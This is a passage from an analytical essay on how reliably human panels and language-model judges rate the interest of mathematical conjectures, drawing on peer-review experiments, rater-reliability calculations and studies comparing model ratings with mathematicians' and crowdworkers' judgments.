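None of these surveys shows how often a second panel would choose the same items as the first. The best evidence comes from another field. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. This is still better than chance, because committees accepting the same numbers of papers at random would both have accepted only about 11.

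Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. The scores were related to later citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

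Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported a larger version of the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The two committees in 2021 disagreed on 23% of the papers, and again a new committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The analysis also suggested that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

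These reviewers judged papers, for correctness and writing as well as interest, so the result may not apply to conjectures. But if panels of mathematicians behave similarly, it is safer to use them to discard the worst half of a list than to pick the best ten conjectures from a thousand.

### What the disagreement consists of

Two ratings can differ because one rater is generous, because the raters like different things, or because one of them was tired. A simple model keeps these apart. Rater j gives conjecture i the rating

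y = qᵢ + bⱼ + tᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where q is the opinion that raters share, b is the rater's general generosity, t is the rater's settled personal taste for that conjecture, and e is whatever would change if the same person rated it again next month. If everyone rates everything, b makes no difference to the ranking. Write Q, T and E for the variances of the other three terms. Then

- the ratings of two different people correlate at Q / (Q + T + E);
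- two ratings by the same person correlate at (Q + T) / (Q + T + E).

When panel members rate some conjectures twice, we can measure how well each person's ratings correlate with their own earlier ones. Subtracting the correlation between different people's ratings gives the share of variation due to stable personal taste. If different people's ratings correlate at 0.3 and the same person's at 0.6, then 30% of the variation is shared opinion, 30% is stable personal taste, and 40% is change from one rating to the next.

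The 0.6 has some basis in a study by Zeki and colleagues, in which mathematicians rated the same 60 equations for beauty twice, two to three weeks apart. Sa and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61, and some ratings changed a lot. In the second round, the mathematicians were in a brain scanner and could choose only "ugly", "neutral" or "beautiful", which probably lowered the correlation. But it seems fair to say, as Sa and colleagues do, that if mathematicians don't always agree with themselves, perhaps one shouldn't expect them to agree with one another.

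Gangloff looked for settled taste without a questionnaire, using mathematicians' past choices of which results to state in their papers' introductions. Gangloff took 500 of the most prolific mathematical authors from 2010 to 2018, with a median of 19 usable papers each, and fitted one model to all their choices. The model gives weights to measurable features of a result, such as how long a chain of earlier results its proof rests on. Gangloff then split each author's papers into two halves, estimated separately from each half how that author's weights differed from the common ones, and correlated the two sets of differences.

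| Where the two sets of papers come from | Correlation |
|---|---|
| the same author | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| random papers in that author's main subject category | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| two different authors | 0.01 |

The range in the first row comes from varying how strongly the model pulls each author toward the common weights. Authors are therefore four to six times as consistent as their subject category, and chance does not explain this. Authors differed most stably in how much they favored results that rest on long chains of earlier ones (0.46) and in how closely their choices followed a model judge's score (0.41).

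Personal taste is thus real, but it made little difference in this test. Adding an author's own weights raised the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008. This probably understates the effect of taste, because the model has no feature for, say, a fondness for planar graphs. But what an author puts in an introduction also depends on how they like to present a paper, so some of the consistency may reflect style rather than taste.

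Mathematicians in different subfields don't seem to look for very different things in a theorem. Gangloff fitted separate weights for each subfield of Mathlib and compared them with a single set for the whole library. The single set did better on all three records of what mathematicians single out, by 0.010 to 0.026 in AUROC, although two of the three confidence intervals included zero. Across about 30 subject categories of research papers, separate weights made essentially no difference. This is partly because each subfield has fewer results to learn from, which makes its weights noisier, but a strong taste peculiar to a subfield should have outweighed that noise.

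This means that a panel gains more from extra people than from extra subfields. A panel of one algebraist, one analyst and one graph theorist reflects the taste of three individuals rather than three fields, and only one of them may understand a given conjecture. Several graph theorists would be better for graph conjectures.

However, the result does not justify asking topologists to judge graph conjectures. Gangloff compared each Mathlib theorem only with others in its own subfield, so the test doesn't measure whether people in one field care about the results of another. Judges also still need specialist knowledge, because a topologist may value a surprising bound as much as a graph theorist does but may not know which bounds are surprising.

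### How many raters, and what they cost

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur with a fresh set of comparable raters. For a single rater it is the first of the two correlations above, r = Q / (Q + T + E). Averaging over k raters leaves the shared opinion alone and divides the rest by k. If the total variance is 1, the shared part is r and the rest is 1 − r, so the reliability of the average is

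R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose that a single rater's reliability, r, is 0.3 and that the researcher wants the panel's average rating to have a reliability of 0.8. By the Spearman–Brown formula, nine raters give 2.7/3.4, or 0.79, and ten give 3/3.7, or 0.81, so the panel needs ten. If each rating takes ten minutes, ten raters need a total of about 1,670 hours to rate 1,000 conjectures, which is close to a full working year for one person.

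Every input here is an assumption, and r matters a great deal.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 | Hours for 1,000 conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 6,000 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 2,667 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1,667 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 667 |

Published results suggest that r could lie anywhere in this table. For equations, Sa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between groups of twelve. Solving the formula for r gives 0.72 / (12 − 11 × 0.72), or about 0.18. The same calculation for their eight proofs gives about 0.1. These figures are low partly because each person compared each item with others only about twice, which gave little information about it. Cortes and Lawrence found that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

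Reliability also depends on what the panel rates. The twenty equations ranged from Euler's identity to the second Bianchi identity, a formula from differential geometry that both British and Chinese mathematicians put last. A generator's surviving conjectures may be much more alike. If the shared opinion Q varies less between conjectures while taste and passing influences stay the same, r falls. It therefore makes sense to have a few people rate perhaps 50 conjectures and to estimate r from their answers before choosing the panel's size.

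The ten minutes per rating is also a guess. In a study of research ideas in natural language processing, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) paid researchers $25 per review, and each review took about half an hour. At about $50 an hour, 1,667 hours of rating would cost about $83,000. If each conjecture also took half an hour, the 10,000 ratings would take 5,000 hours and cost $250,000. A one-line inequality is quicker to read than a research proposal, but deciding whether it follows from known results may take just as long.

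The number of available experts may be a tighter limit than money. If only twenty people in the world work on a topic, 1,667 hours would require more than 80 hours from each of them.

A researcher can save time by having the full panel rate only the most promising conjectures. Suppose two raters read all 1,000 conjectures, and eight more read only the 200 that scored highest. That takes 3,600 ratings (600 hours) instead of 10,000. But some good conjectures will drop out in the first round, because two raters with an r of 0.3 have a combined reliability of only 0.46. Alternatively, a researcher can have a panel rate a small sample and use those ratings to correct a model judge's scores.

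### Averaging the ratings or keeping the differences

The Spearman–Brown calculation counts differences in taste as error. Averaging ten ratings reduces the effect of one rater's bad mood, but it also reduces the effect of one rater's well-founded enthusiasm. Suppose all ten raters give one conjecture a 5, while two give another a 9 and the other eight give it a 4. Both conjectures average 5.0, but only the second has anyone eager to work on it.

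There is still a good case for averaging. In Gangloff's data, a person's own weights added very little to the common ones. Sa and colleagues' British and Chinese groups also agreed closely when each group's choices were pooled. If mathematicians share most of their judgment, a high rating from only one of them is more likely to be a mistake than an insight.

The argument for keeping the differences is that a conjecture needs only a few people who will spend time on it, not majority support. Quaresma and colleagues note that mathematicians call some theorems interesting for global reasons, such as their role in mathematics as a whole, and others for local reasons, such as what they are teaching. A local reason is still a good reason for that mathematician to find a conjecture interesting.

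Which view is right depends on what the raters are asked to judge. How much would follow from a conjecture is partly a matter of fact, so when raters disagree about importance, some of them have probably missed something. Averaging their ratings helps, and asking the outlier to explain may help more. Disagreement about interest fits the second view better, since different people can reasonably want to work on different things.

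Looking for enthusiasts across a long list of conjectures will produce some false ones. If each of ten raters gives a 9 by accident 5% of the time, a worthless conjecture has an 8.6% chance of getting at least two accidental 9s, so about 86 of 1,000 such conjectures would seem to have two admirers. Asking those admirers again some weeks later, without telling them why, removes almost all of the false cases, because two accidental 9s will both recur only about once in 400 times. This takes about 20 minutes per conjecture.

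As a compromise, Gangloff suggests that programs that explore mathematics use the shared weights by default and add a small correction for the community or person they work for. Estimating a personal correction takes a lot of data. Gangloff's test had about 200 results per author on average, and even then the two halves of an author's papers agreed only weakly. A panelist who rates 56 conjectures supplies far less data, so for a panel of that size, keeping every individual rating and looking at the high ones is more practical than modeling each person's taste.

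## Comparing a model's ratings with people's ratings

A panel's ratings are expensive, while a model returns a rating in seconds for very little money. To find out whether a model's ratings can replace a panel's, researchers have people and models rate the same statements and compare the answers. The most detailed comparison in mathematics is by Mishra and colleagues, who first posted it in November 2025 and have since extended it. Their human raters were not research mathematicians and their statements were contest problems, so some of their results are much more relevant to conjectures than others.

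### Crowdworkers, models and contest problems

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They asked people to join only if they found math problems interesting. The researchers took eight problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of school contests, and wrote a variant of each by changing the numbers, adding or removing a step, or making the wording ambiguous. In one problem, Lucius counts backward by sevens from 100 and the reader has to find his tenth number. In the variant, the reader has to find the fifth. Two control problems, a system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", brought the total to 18.

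Each person rated ten problems: both controls and one version of each of the other eight. They had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The researchers then removed six people who had rated the interest of 28 + 13 above 90. That left 57 people, or about 28 for each version of a problem.

Twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, received almost the same instructions. They included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, DeepSeek R1, and three models from Mistral. For each model, the researchers averaged its ratings of each problem and correlated these averages with people's. The squared correlation, which they report as R², ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 (correlations of 0.69 to 0.88), and the Mistral models did best. Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings would not change this R².

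Including the sum 28 + 13 probably makes the model's ratings agree more closely with people's than they would on a list of serious candidates. Here are invented average ratings for five problems.

| Problem | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 55 |
| B | 55 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 55 |
| D | 65 | 65 |
| 28 + 13 | 10 | 10 |

For A to D alone, the correlation is 0, so the model's ratings don't help in choosing among them. With the trivial sum included, R² rises to 0.91. The real data are surely less extreme, but a high R² on a list that mixes trivial and serious items doesn't guarantee that a judge can rank the serious ones.

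### How high the agreement could go

Mishra and colleagues measured how well people agree with one another by repeatedly splitting their participants into random halves and comparing the halves' average ratings. The R² between halves was 0.72 (0.71 in the appendix, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.87). They treat this as a noise ceiling, the highest R² any judge could achieve given how much people's ratings vary. However, the best model had an R² of 0.78, which is above that ceiling.

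This is because the two figures come from different comparisons. When the researchers split the participants, they compared the average of about 14 people with the average of about 14 others, and both averages are noisy. They compared each model with the average of everyone who rated a problem, which is less noisy.

The same data give a better ceiling, although the following calculation is not in the paper. An R² of 0.72 means that the two halves correlate at √0.72, or about 0.85. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the full group, which has twice as many raters:

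2 × 0.85 / (1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.92.

About 92% of the variation in the full averages reflects opinions that a new group of similar people would share, and the other 8% depends on who happened to take part. A judge that matched the shared opinion exactly would explain only the 92%, so the ceiling for R² is about 0.92.

| Judge | R² with the full human average |
|---|---|
| Weakest of the twelve models | 0.48 |
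| Best of the twelve models | 0.78 |
| A second group of people of the same size (calculated) | 0.84 |
| Perfect knowledge of the shared opinion (calculated) | 0.92 |

The second group would reach only 0.92², or about 0.84, because its averages would be noisy too. The best model therefore comes fairly close to a new group of 28 people but does not beat them.

These numbers are imprecise, so they are a weak basis for choosing between two of these models. The interval from 0.53 to 0.87 for the split halves implies a ceiling between 0.84 and 0.97. The small number of problems is a larger source of uncertainty. If the 18 problems were independent, the usual approximation would give a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.91 for the best model's R², and from 0.11 to 0.77 for the weakest model's. But 16 of them form eight pairs of near-twins, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

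*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) makes a similar correction when comparing model critics with experts' ratings of 98 research proposals. Most proposals had only two or three ratings, and when these were randomly split in half, the two halves' novelty scores correlated at just 0.262. The full set has twice as many ratings as each half, which raises the estimated reliability to about 0.42. Even a perfect judge would therefore correlate with the full averages at only √0.42, or about 0.65.

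### Matching the spread of opinions

Two sets of ratings can have the same average but very different spreads. Suppose four people rate a problem 10, 40, 60 and 90, while a model's four ratings are 45, 50, 50 and 55. Both averages are 50, but the model's ratings don't reflect how strongly the people disagreed.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of ratings has to move to become the other. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between ratings when both lists are sorted and paired in order, lowest with lowest and so on.

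| | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Second | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Third | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Highest | 90 | 55 | 35 |

The distance is 90/4, or 22.5 points. It is always at least as large as the difference between the two averages, so a large value can mean that a model's ratings are spread too narrowly, that they are too high or too low, or both.

Mishra and colleagues computed this distance for each problem and averaged over the problems.

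| Compared with people's ratings | Distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People (one half against the other) | 9.5 | 7.8–11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 9.3–16.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 13.5–18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 18.3–24.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 18.7–25.5 |

Mistral 7B surprisingly comes closest, though it is a small model and far weaker at mathematics than GPT-5 or o3. This is partly due to random sampling. Its distance is 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0, but the same model's distance rises to 19.0 at 0.3, where its most likely answers dominate.

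People's ratings differ partly because each person has their own stable tastes, while one model's repeated ratings differ because of sampling. A model can therefore reproduce the spread of a crowd's ratings without representing any individual's tastes. This hardly affects a ranking of conjectures by average rating, but it matters to a researcher looking for conjectures that a few specialists would love, because a high rating among 20 samples from one model is no evidence that such specialists exist.

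### Pooling several models

Different models have different settled preferences, so Mishra and colleagues also pooled the answers of several models. The pool closest to people's ratings, made up of the three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07, slightly less than the 9.5 between two halves of the human sample. The farthest pool, GPT-5 with o3, had a distance of 20.6.

Pooling models can work even when each one matches people poorly. In the example above, four people gave ratings of 10, 40, 60 and 90. If model A answers 10 or 20 equally often, and model B answers 80 or 90 equally often, each is at a distance of 35 from the people. Their pooled answers are 10, 20, 80 and 90, which reduces the distance to 10. This helps to explain how o3, the furthest from people on its own, could appear in all three of the best pools. GPT-5 adds little to o3 because OpenAI's three models rate so similarly,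 with an average correlation of 0.95.

The 9.07 probably overstates how well the pool matches people. Twelve models can form 781 different pools of two to four members, and the researchers used the same human ratings to rank the pools and to report their fit. Some pool was bound to fit well by luck, and only new problems would show whether this one still does. The human figure of 9.5 compares two small halves, and small samples differ by chance, so the pool's lower figure doesn't show that it resembles people better than they resemble one another.

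Pooling fixes the spread, and the published results don't show whether it also improves the ranking of problems.

### Interest, difficulty and reasons

Most of the models tended to rate harder problems as more interesting. Across the 18 problems, the R² between interest and difficulty ratings was 0.96 for o3, 0.93 for QwQ, and about 0.90 for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen Thinking, all of which are reasoning models. It was 0.86 for GPT-5 and almost as high for several models that answer directly, compared with 0.47 for people.

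Part of that gap comes from how the figures were calculated. The 0.47 is the average of R² values calculated separately for each person, from ten single ratings of interest and ten of difficulty. The models' figures come from averages of many answers, and averaging reduces random variation that would weaken a correlation. The format may also have contributed, because each model gave both ratings in one reply and could have adjusted the second to fit the first. A fairer comparison would average people's interest and difficulty ratings for each problem, then correlate those averages across problems.

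Even so, correlations above 0.9 mean that the ratings of interest reflect very little besides difficulty. That may be harmless for school contests, because the easy problems on the list really were dull. It would be a serious fault in judging conjectures, because a model that confuses difficulty with interest would give a high rating to the pointless question about the prime factors of a random 400-digit number. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can easily test for this by asking for the two ratings in separate conversations and correlating them.

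The reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought about the school problems they rated as dull. This pattern disappeared on Olympiad problems, so the length of a model's reasoning is unlikely to be a useful shortcut for rating research mathematics.

Mishra and colleagues drew their evidence about reasons from their survey of 48 Olympiad contestants. Most problems in that survey had only one or two raters, too few to compare ratings problem by problem. But the contestants had also rated how important each of eleven factors generally is, from "not important" to "very important", before they saw any problems. The researchers asked each model the same question 50 times. For every factor, the contestants' answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave only one or two different answers. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B came close to the human pattern.

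This shows that the models don't reproduce the variety of human reasons. It is weaker evidence that the models' reasons are wrong, because asking one model 50 times is more like asking one contestant 50 times than asking 50 contestants. A model that always calls elegance "very important" may still agree with the typical contestant.

### Problems written by models

In practice, a model judge has to rank text that another model wrote. The extended version of the study includes a test close to this, and the results are much worse.

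Mishra and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, Qwen Thinking and o3 for 30 interesting competition problems each. They discarded 12 invalid problems, all from Mistral 7B, and had people rate 24 of the rest, with 15 raters per problem. The average ratings for the three models were between 59 and 63, but ratings for individual problems varied a lot. For example, raters gave 82.6 to a Qwen Thinking problem about how many four-digit numbers have equal digit sums in their odd and even positions, but only 43.5 to another Qwen Thinking problem, which was to find the 15th positive integer whose digits sum to 10.

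The models predicted these differences poorly. Ratings from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.336 with people's ratings, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Its R² was 0.11, while even the weakest model reached 0.48 on the human-written problems. With only 24 problems, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.08 to 0.65. Chance probably inflated the 0.336 figure, since it is the highest of several models' results.

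Models that agreed more with people's ratings of human-written contest problems did not tend to agree more with their ratings of generated problems. Across the models, the correlation between the two levels of agreement was −0.45. This is not significant (p = 0.165), but it gives no reason to expect the best judge of contest problems to also be the best judge of a generator's output.

Noise in the human ratings could explain some of the drop. The averages published for the highest- and lowest-rated problems range from 43.5 to 82.6, with margins of about 13 points either way. A rough calculation from these figures, again not in the paper, puts the reliability of the human averages at around one half, so a perfect judge would have correlated with them at about 0.7. The correlation of 0.336 is less than half of that limit, whereas on the human-written problems, the best model reached about 92%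 of the corresponding limit.

The range of quality probably matters too. The second set had no equivalent of 28 + 13, and all its problems came from models that had been asked for something interesting. Mishra and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that model-written problems are a different kind of text. When they mapped problems by similarity of wording and content, the human-written and model-written ones formed separate clusters.

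Conjectures that survive a generator's filters have all these features. A model or program wrote them, they resemble one another, and the filters have removed most of the trivial ones. The 0.336, despite its wide interval, is therefore a better guide to conjecture rating than the 0.78.

The result is still about crowdworkers, whose taste is a questionable standard. One of their favorites, with an average rating of 75.3, was an exercise by Mistral 7B that asks for the remainder when d is divided by i, with d and i each defined by a pair of linear equations. As printed, the equations give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so there is no whole-number remainder. A model that correctly gave this problem a low rating would have agreed less with the crowdworkers.

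### Mathematicians and current models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had several mathematicians and a current model rate the same conjectures. Gangloff compared a model judge with mathematicians' recorded selections of known theorems. Two papers from November 2026 come closer, but each relied on a single mathematician.

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) tested a method in which Claude Opus 5.5 maps how the theorems in related papers extend one another before it proposes a conjecture. For each of 30 papers, the model made one conjecture this way and one after searching without a set method. Three other models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then chose the better conjecture in each pair.

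One of the papers concerned Wythoff Nim, a game in which players remove tokens from two piles. Its main theorem is that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the old pattern of losing positions eventually returns, shifted by a whole number. The free search led to a more detailed conjecture about the same game, for the case where the relabeled positions form a rectangle. The mapping method led to a broader conjecture, about any finite relabeling in a family of related games. The model judges preferred the broader one.

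A mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared those 12 pairs without knowing which method had produced which conjecture. The mathematician agreed with the majority of the model judges on 9 pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The mathematician preferred the mapping method's conjecture in 8 of the 12 pairs, and the published kappa is consistent with a majority of the models preferring it in 7. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree 53% of the time, since they would both pick it with probability 8/12 × 7/12 and both reject it with probability 4/12 × 5/12. The observed agreement was 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.47, which is usually called moderate.

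With 12 pairs, the underlying rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The models also had the findings of an earlier review, in which one model raised objections to each conjecture and others checked them. The result is encouraging for that whole procedure, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with the statements alone. It also doesn't show whether the mathematician shared the models' priorities. Across all 30 papers, the models rated the mapping method's conjectures as more significant and ambitious but less plausible.

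In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician and Google's Gemma-4-31B score the same 15 conjectures, all written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.85. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's scores were on average 0.16 higher than the mathematician's, and the two scores typically differed by 0.27. A fixed cut-off such as 0.8 would therefore let through many more conjectures with Gemma's scores than with the mathematician's.

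The scores also measured something narrower than how interesting a conjecture was. Each conjecture was an attempt to recover a theorem from the material that precedes it in a paper, and the scoring guide covered relevance to that theorem as well as clarity, plausibility and usefulness. A judge that can see the theorem has a much easier task than one that must decide whether a new statement is worth pursuing.

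Mathematicians have judged larger sets of machine-written questions, but without a model's ratings for comparison. For *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026), people checked 665 model-written problems in differential geometry. Many were unknown to experts and worth research, but the paper calls them "not so exciting". Researchers already use model ratings on a large scale. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) collects conjectures from new mathematics papers and uses GPT-5 Mini to estimate how interesting each one is. Its June 2026 collection held 3,030 conjectures that the model had labeled as open. The mathematicians who posed them are easy to identify, so a collection like this would be well suited to comparing their ratings with the model's.

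### Larger comparisons in other sciences

Samples are much bigger outside mathematics. In an early example, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,451 model-written project ideas from 1 to 5 for interest. Each idea combined the leader's own research with a colleague's. The most common rating was 1, and only a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

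Gu and Krenn then had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, predict which ideas the leaders would like. The models were given two ideas at a time, along with information about the leader's research, and had to pick the more interesting one. After at least 22,000 comparisons, the researchers ranked 2,996 ideas with the Elo system used in chess. The AUROC for picking out ideas rated 4 or 5 was 0.604 for GPT-3.5 and 0.674 for GPT-4o. A small neural network reached 0.632 using only data about how the ideas' concepts are connected in the scientific literature, without the text of the ideas.

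An AUROC of 0.674 is better than guessing but still leaves many mistakes. Each idea had only one rater, so the number of mistakes a better judge could avoid can't be calculated.

It is not clear that newer models' ratings match people's any better. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged hypotheses that models had written from the scientists' own recent papers. The sample covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not mathematics. Three prompted models rated the same hypotheses, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard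 deviation by only 0.33 points.

The correlation of 0.35 is less bad than it looks, because the scientists' ratings appear to be individual opinions rather than panel averages. If one rater's reliability is 0.3, even a judge that matched the raters' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with that rater at only about 0.55 (√0.3).

Training on human ratings helped a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, predict them. Bao and colleagues trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. As a rough comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another's preferences 61% of the time. Training a judge of conjectures the same way would require many more ratings from mathematicians than anyone seems to have collected.

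Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about prompted models. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts with advanced training in computer science compared ten pairs of AI-generated research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another (58%). In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts agreed 60% of the time on which research questions were less obvious, but agreement between experts and models was as low as 22%.

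One difference between the tasks may explain this. The research reports all came from AI systems, while the other study compared model-written questions with reference questions, and its model judges tended to favor the model-written ones. If that bias also affects conjectures, a model judge could rank a generator's conjectures reasonably well against one another and still rate them too highly relative to human ones. Adding a few well-regarded human conjectures to the list, as a fixed point for a relative scale, would then make the generator's output look better than it is.

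## Checking a model's ratings against the results mathematicians single out

Few research mathematicians have rated statements for a study, but every research mathematician chooses which results to name, list, cite or put in an introduction. In November 2026 Gangloff used thousands of these choices to test model judges. The tests are far larger than any comparison with a panel, and they use real mathematics instead of contest problems. Their main limitations are that the statements already had proofs and that the judges were models from 2024.

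### Three records in one library

Volunteers write Mathlib. Gangloff took a recent version and kept only the 237,115 theorems that people had written by hand. Three records show which of these theorems mathematicians singled out.

| Record | What counts as a selection | Theorems selected |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | the introduction to the theorem's file lists it as a main result | 3,205 |
| Listed | one of four curated lists links to it | 414 |
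| Named | the note attached to it uses a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" | 1,684 |

Different people made these choices at different times. Contributors mark the main results of a file when they write or revise it, while a theorem may be named or added to a list decades after it was first proved. Any two of the records share only 3% to 10% of the theorems found in either.

All three markers are imperfect. The template in the Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* has a section for main results, but an older version of the community's documentation rules made that section optional, so a theorem may be unmarked only because its file lacks one. The search for names also picked up phrases such as "Key technical lemma". Gangloff therefore repeated the tests on the 1,098 theorems with a proper name, and the conclusions held.

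Mathlib has high standards and too few reviewers, as the blogger thequantummilkman notes in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, so even the theorems that nobody singled out are there because someone decided they belonged. Ranking Mathlib's theorems is therefore more like ranking the conjectures that survive a generator's filters than like sorting the generator's raw output.

### What a selection says about interest

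Nobody has recorded how interesting each of these theorems is, so Gangloff needs an assumption that connects selections with interest. The assumption, called monotone selection, is that a group is more likely to single out a theorem if it finds the theorem more interesting. If I(x) is the interest of theorem x to the group, then

P(the group selects x) = F(I(x)),

where F is some increasing function. Each group can have its own F, so the assumption allows for both generous and strict curators.

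Even if the assumption holds exactly, a perfect judge of interest can score well below 1. Suppose a library has 100 interesting theorems and 1,000 routine lemmas. Curators select each theorem with probability 20% and each lemma with probability 1%, so on average they select 20 theorems and 10 lemmas. A perfect judge gives all the theorems one score and all the lemmas a lower one. Pairing every selected item with every unselected one gives the following results.

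| Selected | Unselected | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| theorem | lemma | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| theorem | theorem | 1,600 | 800 (ties) |
| lemma | lemma | 9,900 | 4,950 (ties) |
| lemma | theorem | 800 | 0 |

The AUROC is 25,550/32,100, or about 0.80. An AUROC of 0.80 on real selections could therefore mean that a judge is nearly perfect or that it could still improve a lot. With a panel, a researcher can split the raters in half to estimate the highest AUROC a judge could achieve. That doesn't work here, because each record contains only one yes-or-no decision per theorem.

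The assumption that people single out theorems for their interest fails when they choose one for another reason, such as its author's fame, its priority or its convenience for teaching. Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, measured the effect of fame outside mathematics, using emails that announced new proposals for internet standards. When there were unusually many proposals, the emails replaced authors' names with "et al." The names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors.

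One of the four curated lists, the Lean community's *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, comes from the French curriculum. Massot (2020), in *Undergraduate math list*, proposed using the syllabus of the agrégation, the national exam for future high-school teachers, because France already had it in a standard format. The theorems on this list are the ones French teachers have to know, which are not quite the same as the ones mathematicians find interesting.

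Another list, compiled by Paul and Jack Abad in 1999, contains a hundred famous theorems but omits the Atiyah–Singer index theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. In *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, Wiedijk (2026) tracks which of the hundred computers have checked, and calls the selection "rather arbitrary". Slides from the University of Texas, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, give the Abads' criteria as a theorem's place in the literature, the quality of its proof and the unexpectedness of the result. Only the last could apply to a new conjecture. A longer list, from Wikipedia, has more than a thousand theorems. In the online discussion *1000-plus theorems project* (Bailey, 2024), Joseph Myers pointed out that it favors theorems with a short name and their own article. It also seemed to leave out theorems that people still call conjectures, such as the Poincaré conjecture.

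Such distortions matter more if a judge can detect them. A judge can't see an author's fame in a statement without names, so fame mostly adds noise, which pulls every AUROC toward 0.5. But if theorems that are easy to teach also have short statements, a judge that rates short statements highly will look better than it is. Gangloff does not count fashion as a distortion, because results in a popular area are more interesting to people at the time. That is consistent, but it means that selections from 2015 measure what mathematicians found interesting then.

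### A model judge against simple measurements

Gangloff's main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which rated statements without their names from 0 to 9. The alternative was a weighted sum of measurable features of a theorem. Some features describe the statement: its length, how many assumptions it makes, how much it differs from earlier statements, and how predictable its wording is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and its height, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. A program fitted the weights to mathematicians' selections in four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, without splitting any file's theorems between the two parts.

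As in the tests of subfield taste, the AUROCs compare theorems only within a subfield.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features of the statement only | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Features of the proof only | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |

The formula with all the features beats the judge on every record, but it uses information from the proofs, which the judge did not have. An open conjecture has no proof to measure, so the relevant comparison is between the first and third rows. In that comparison, the judge leads by 0.085 on marked theorems and trails by 0.026 on named ones. Its lead of 0.014 on listed theorems is too small to mean much with only 414 selections.

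The marked theorems are probably the best guide to conjectures. Contributors choose them while working on a file, without waiting for them to become famous, and the judge improves predictions most for this group. But proofs also matter most for this group, since adding proof features to statement features raises the AUROC by 0.108.

The statement features also had an advantage that they would lose on new conjectures. The program fitted their weights to the same kind of selections it had to predict, while the judge had no such training. When Gangloff applied weights from one record to another, the AUROC fell by 0.018 to 0.077. On marked theorems, weights from the curated lists reached an AUROC of 0.737 and weights from the names reached 0.706. Both are below the judge's 0.759, even though these formulas also drew on the theorems' proofs and later use. No comparable record of selected conjectures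 exists, so a formula for rating conjectures would have to borrow its weights from theorems.

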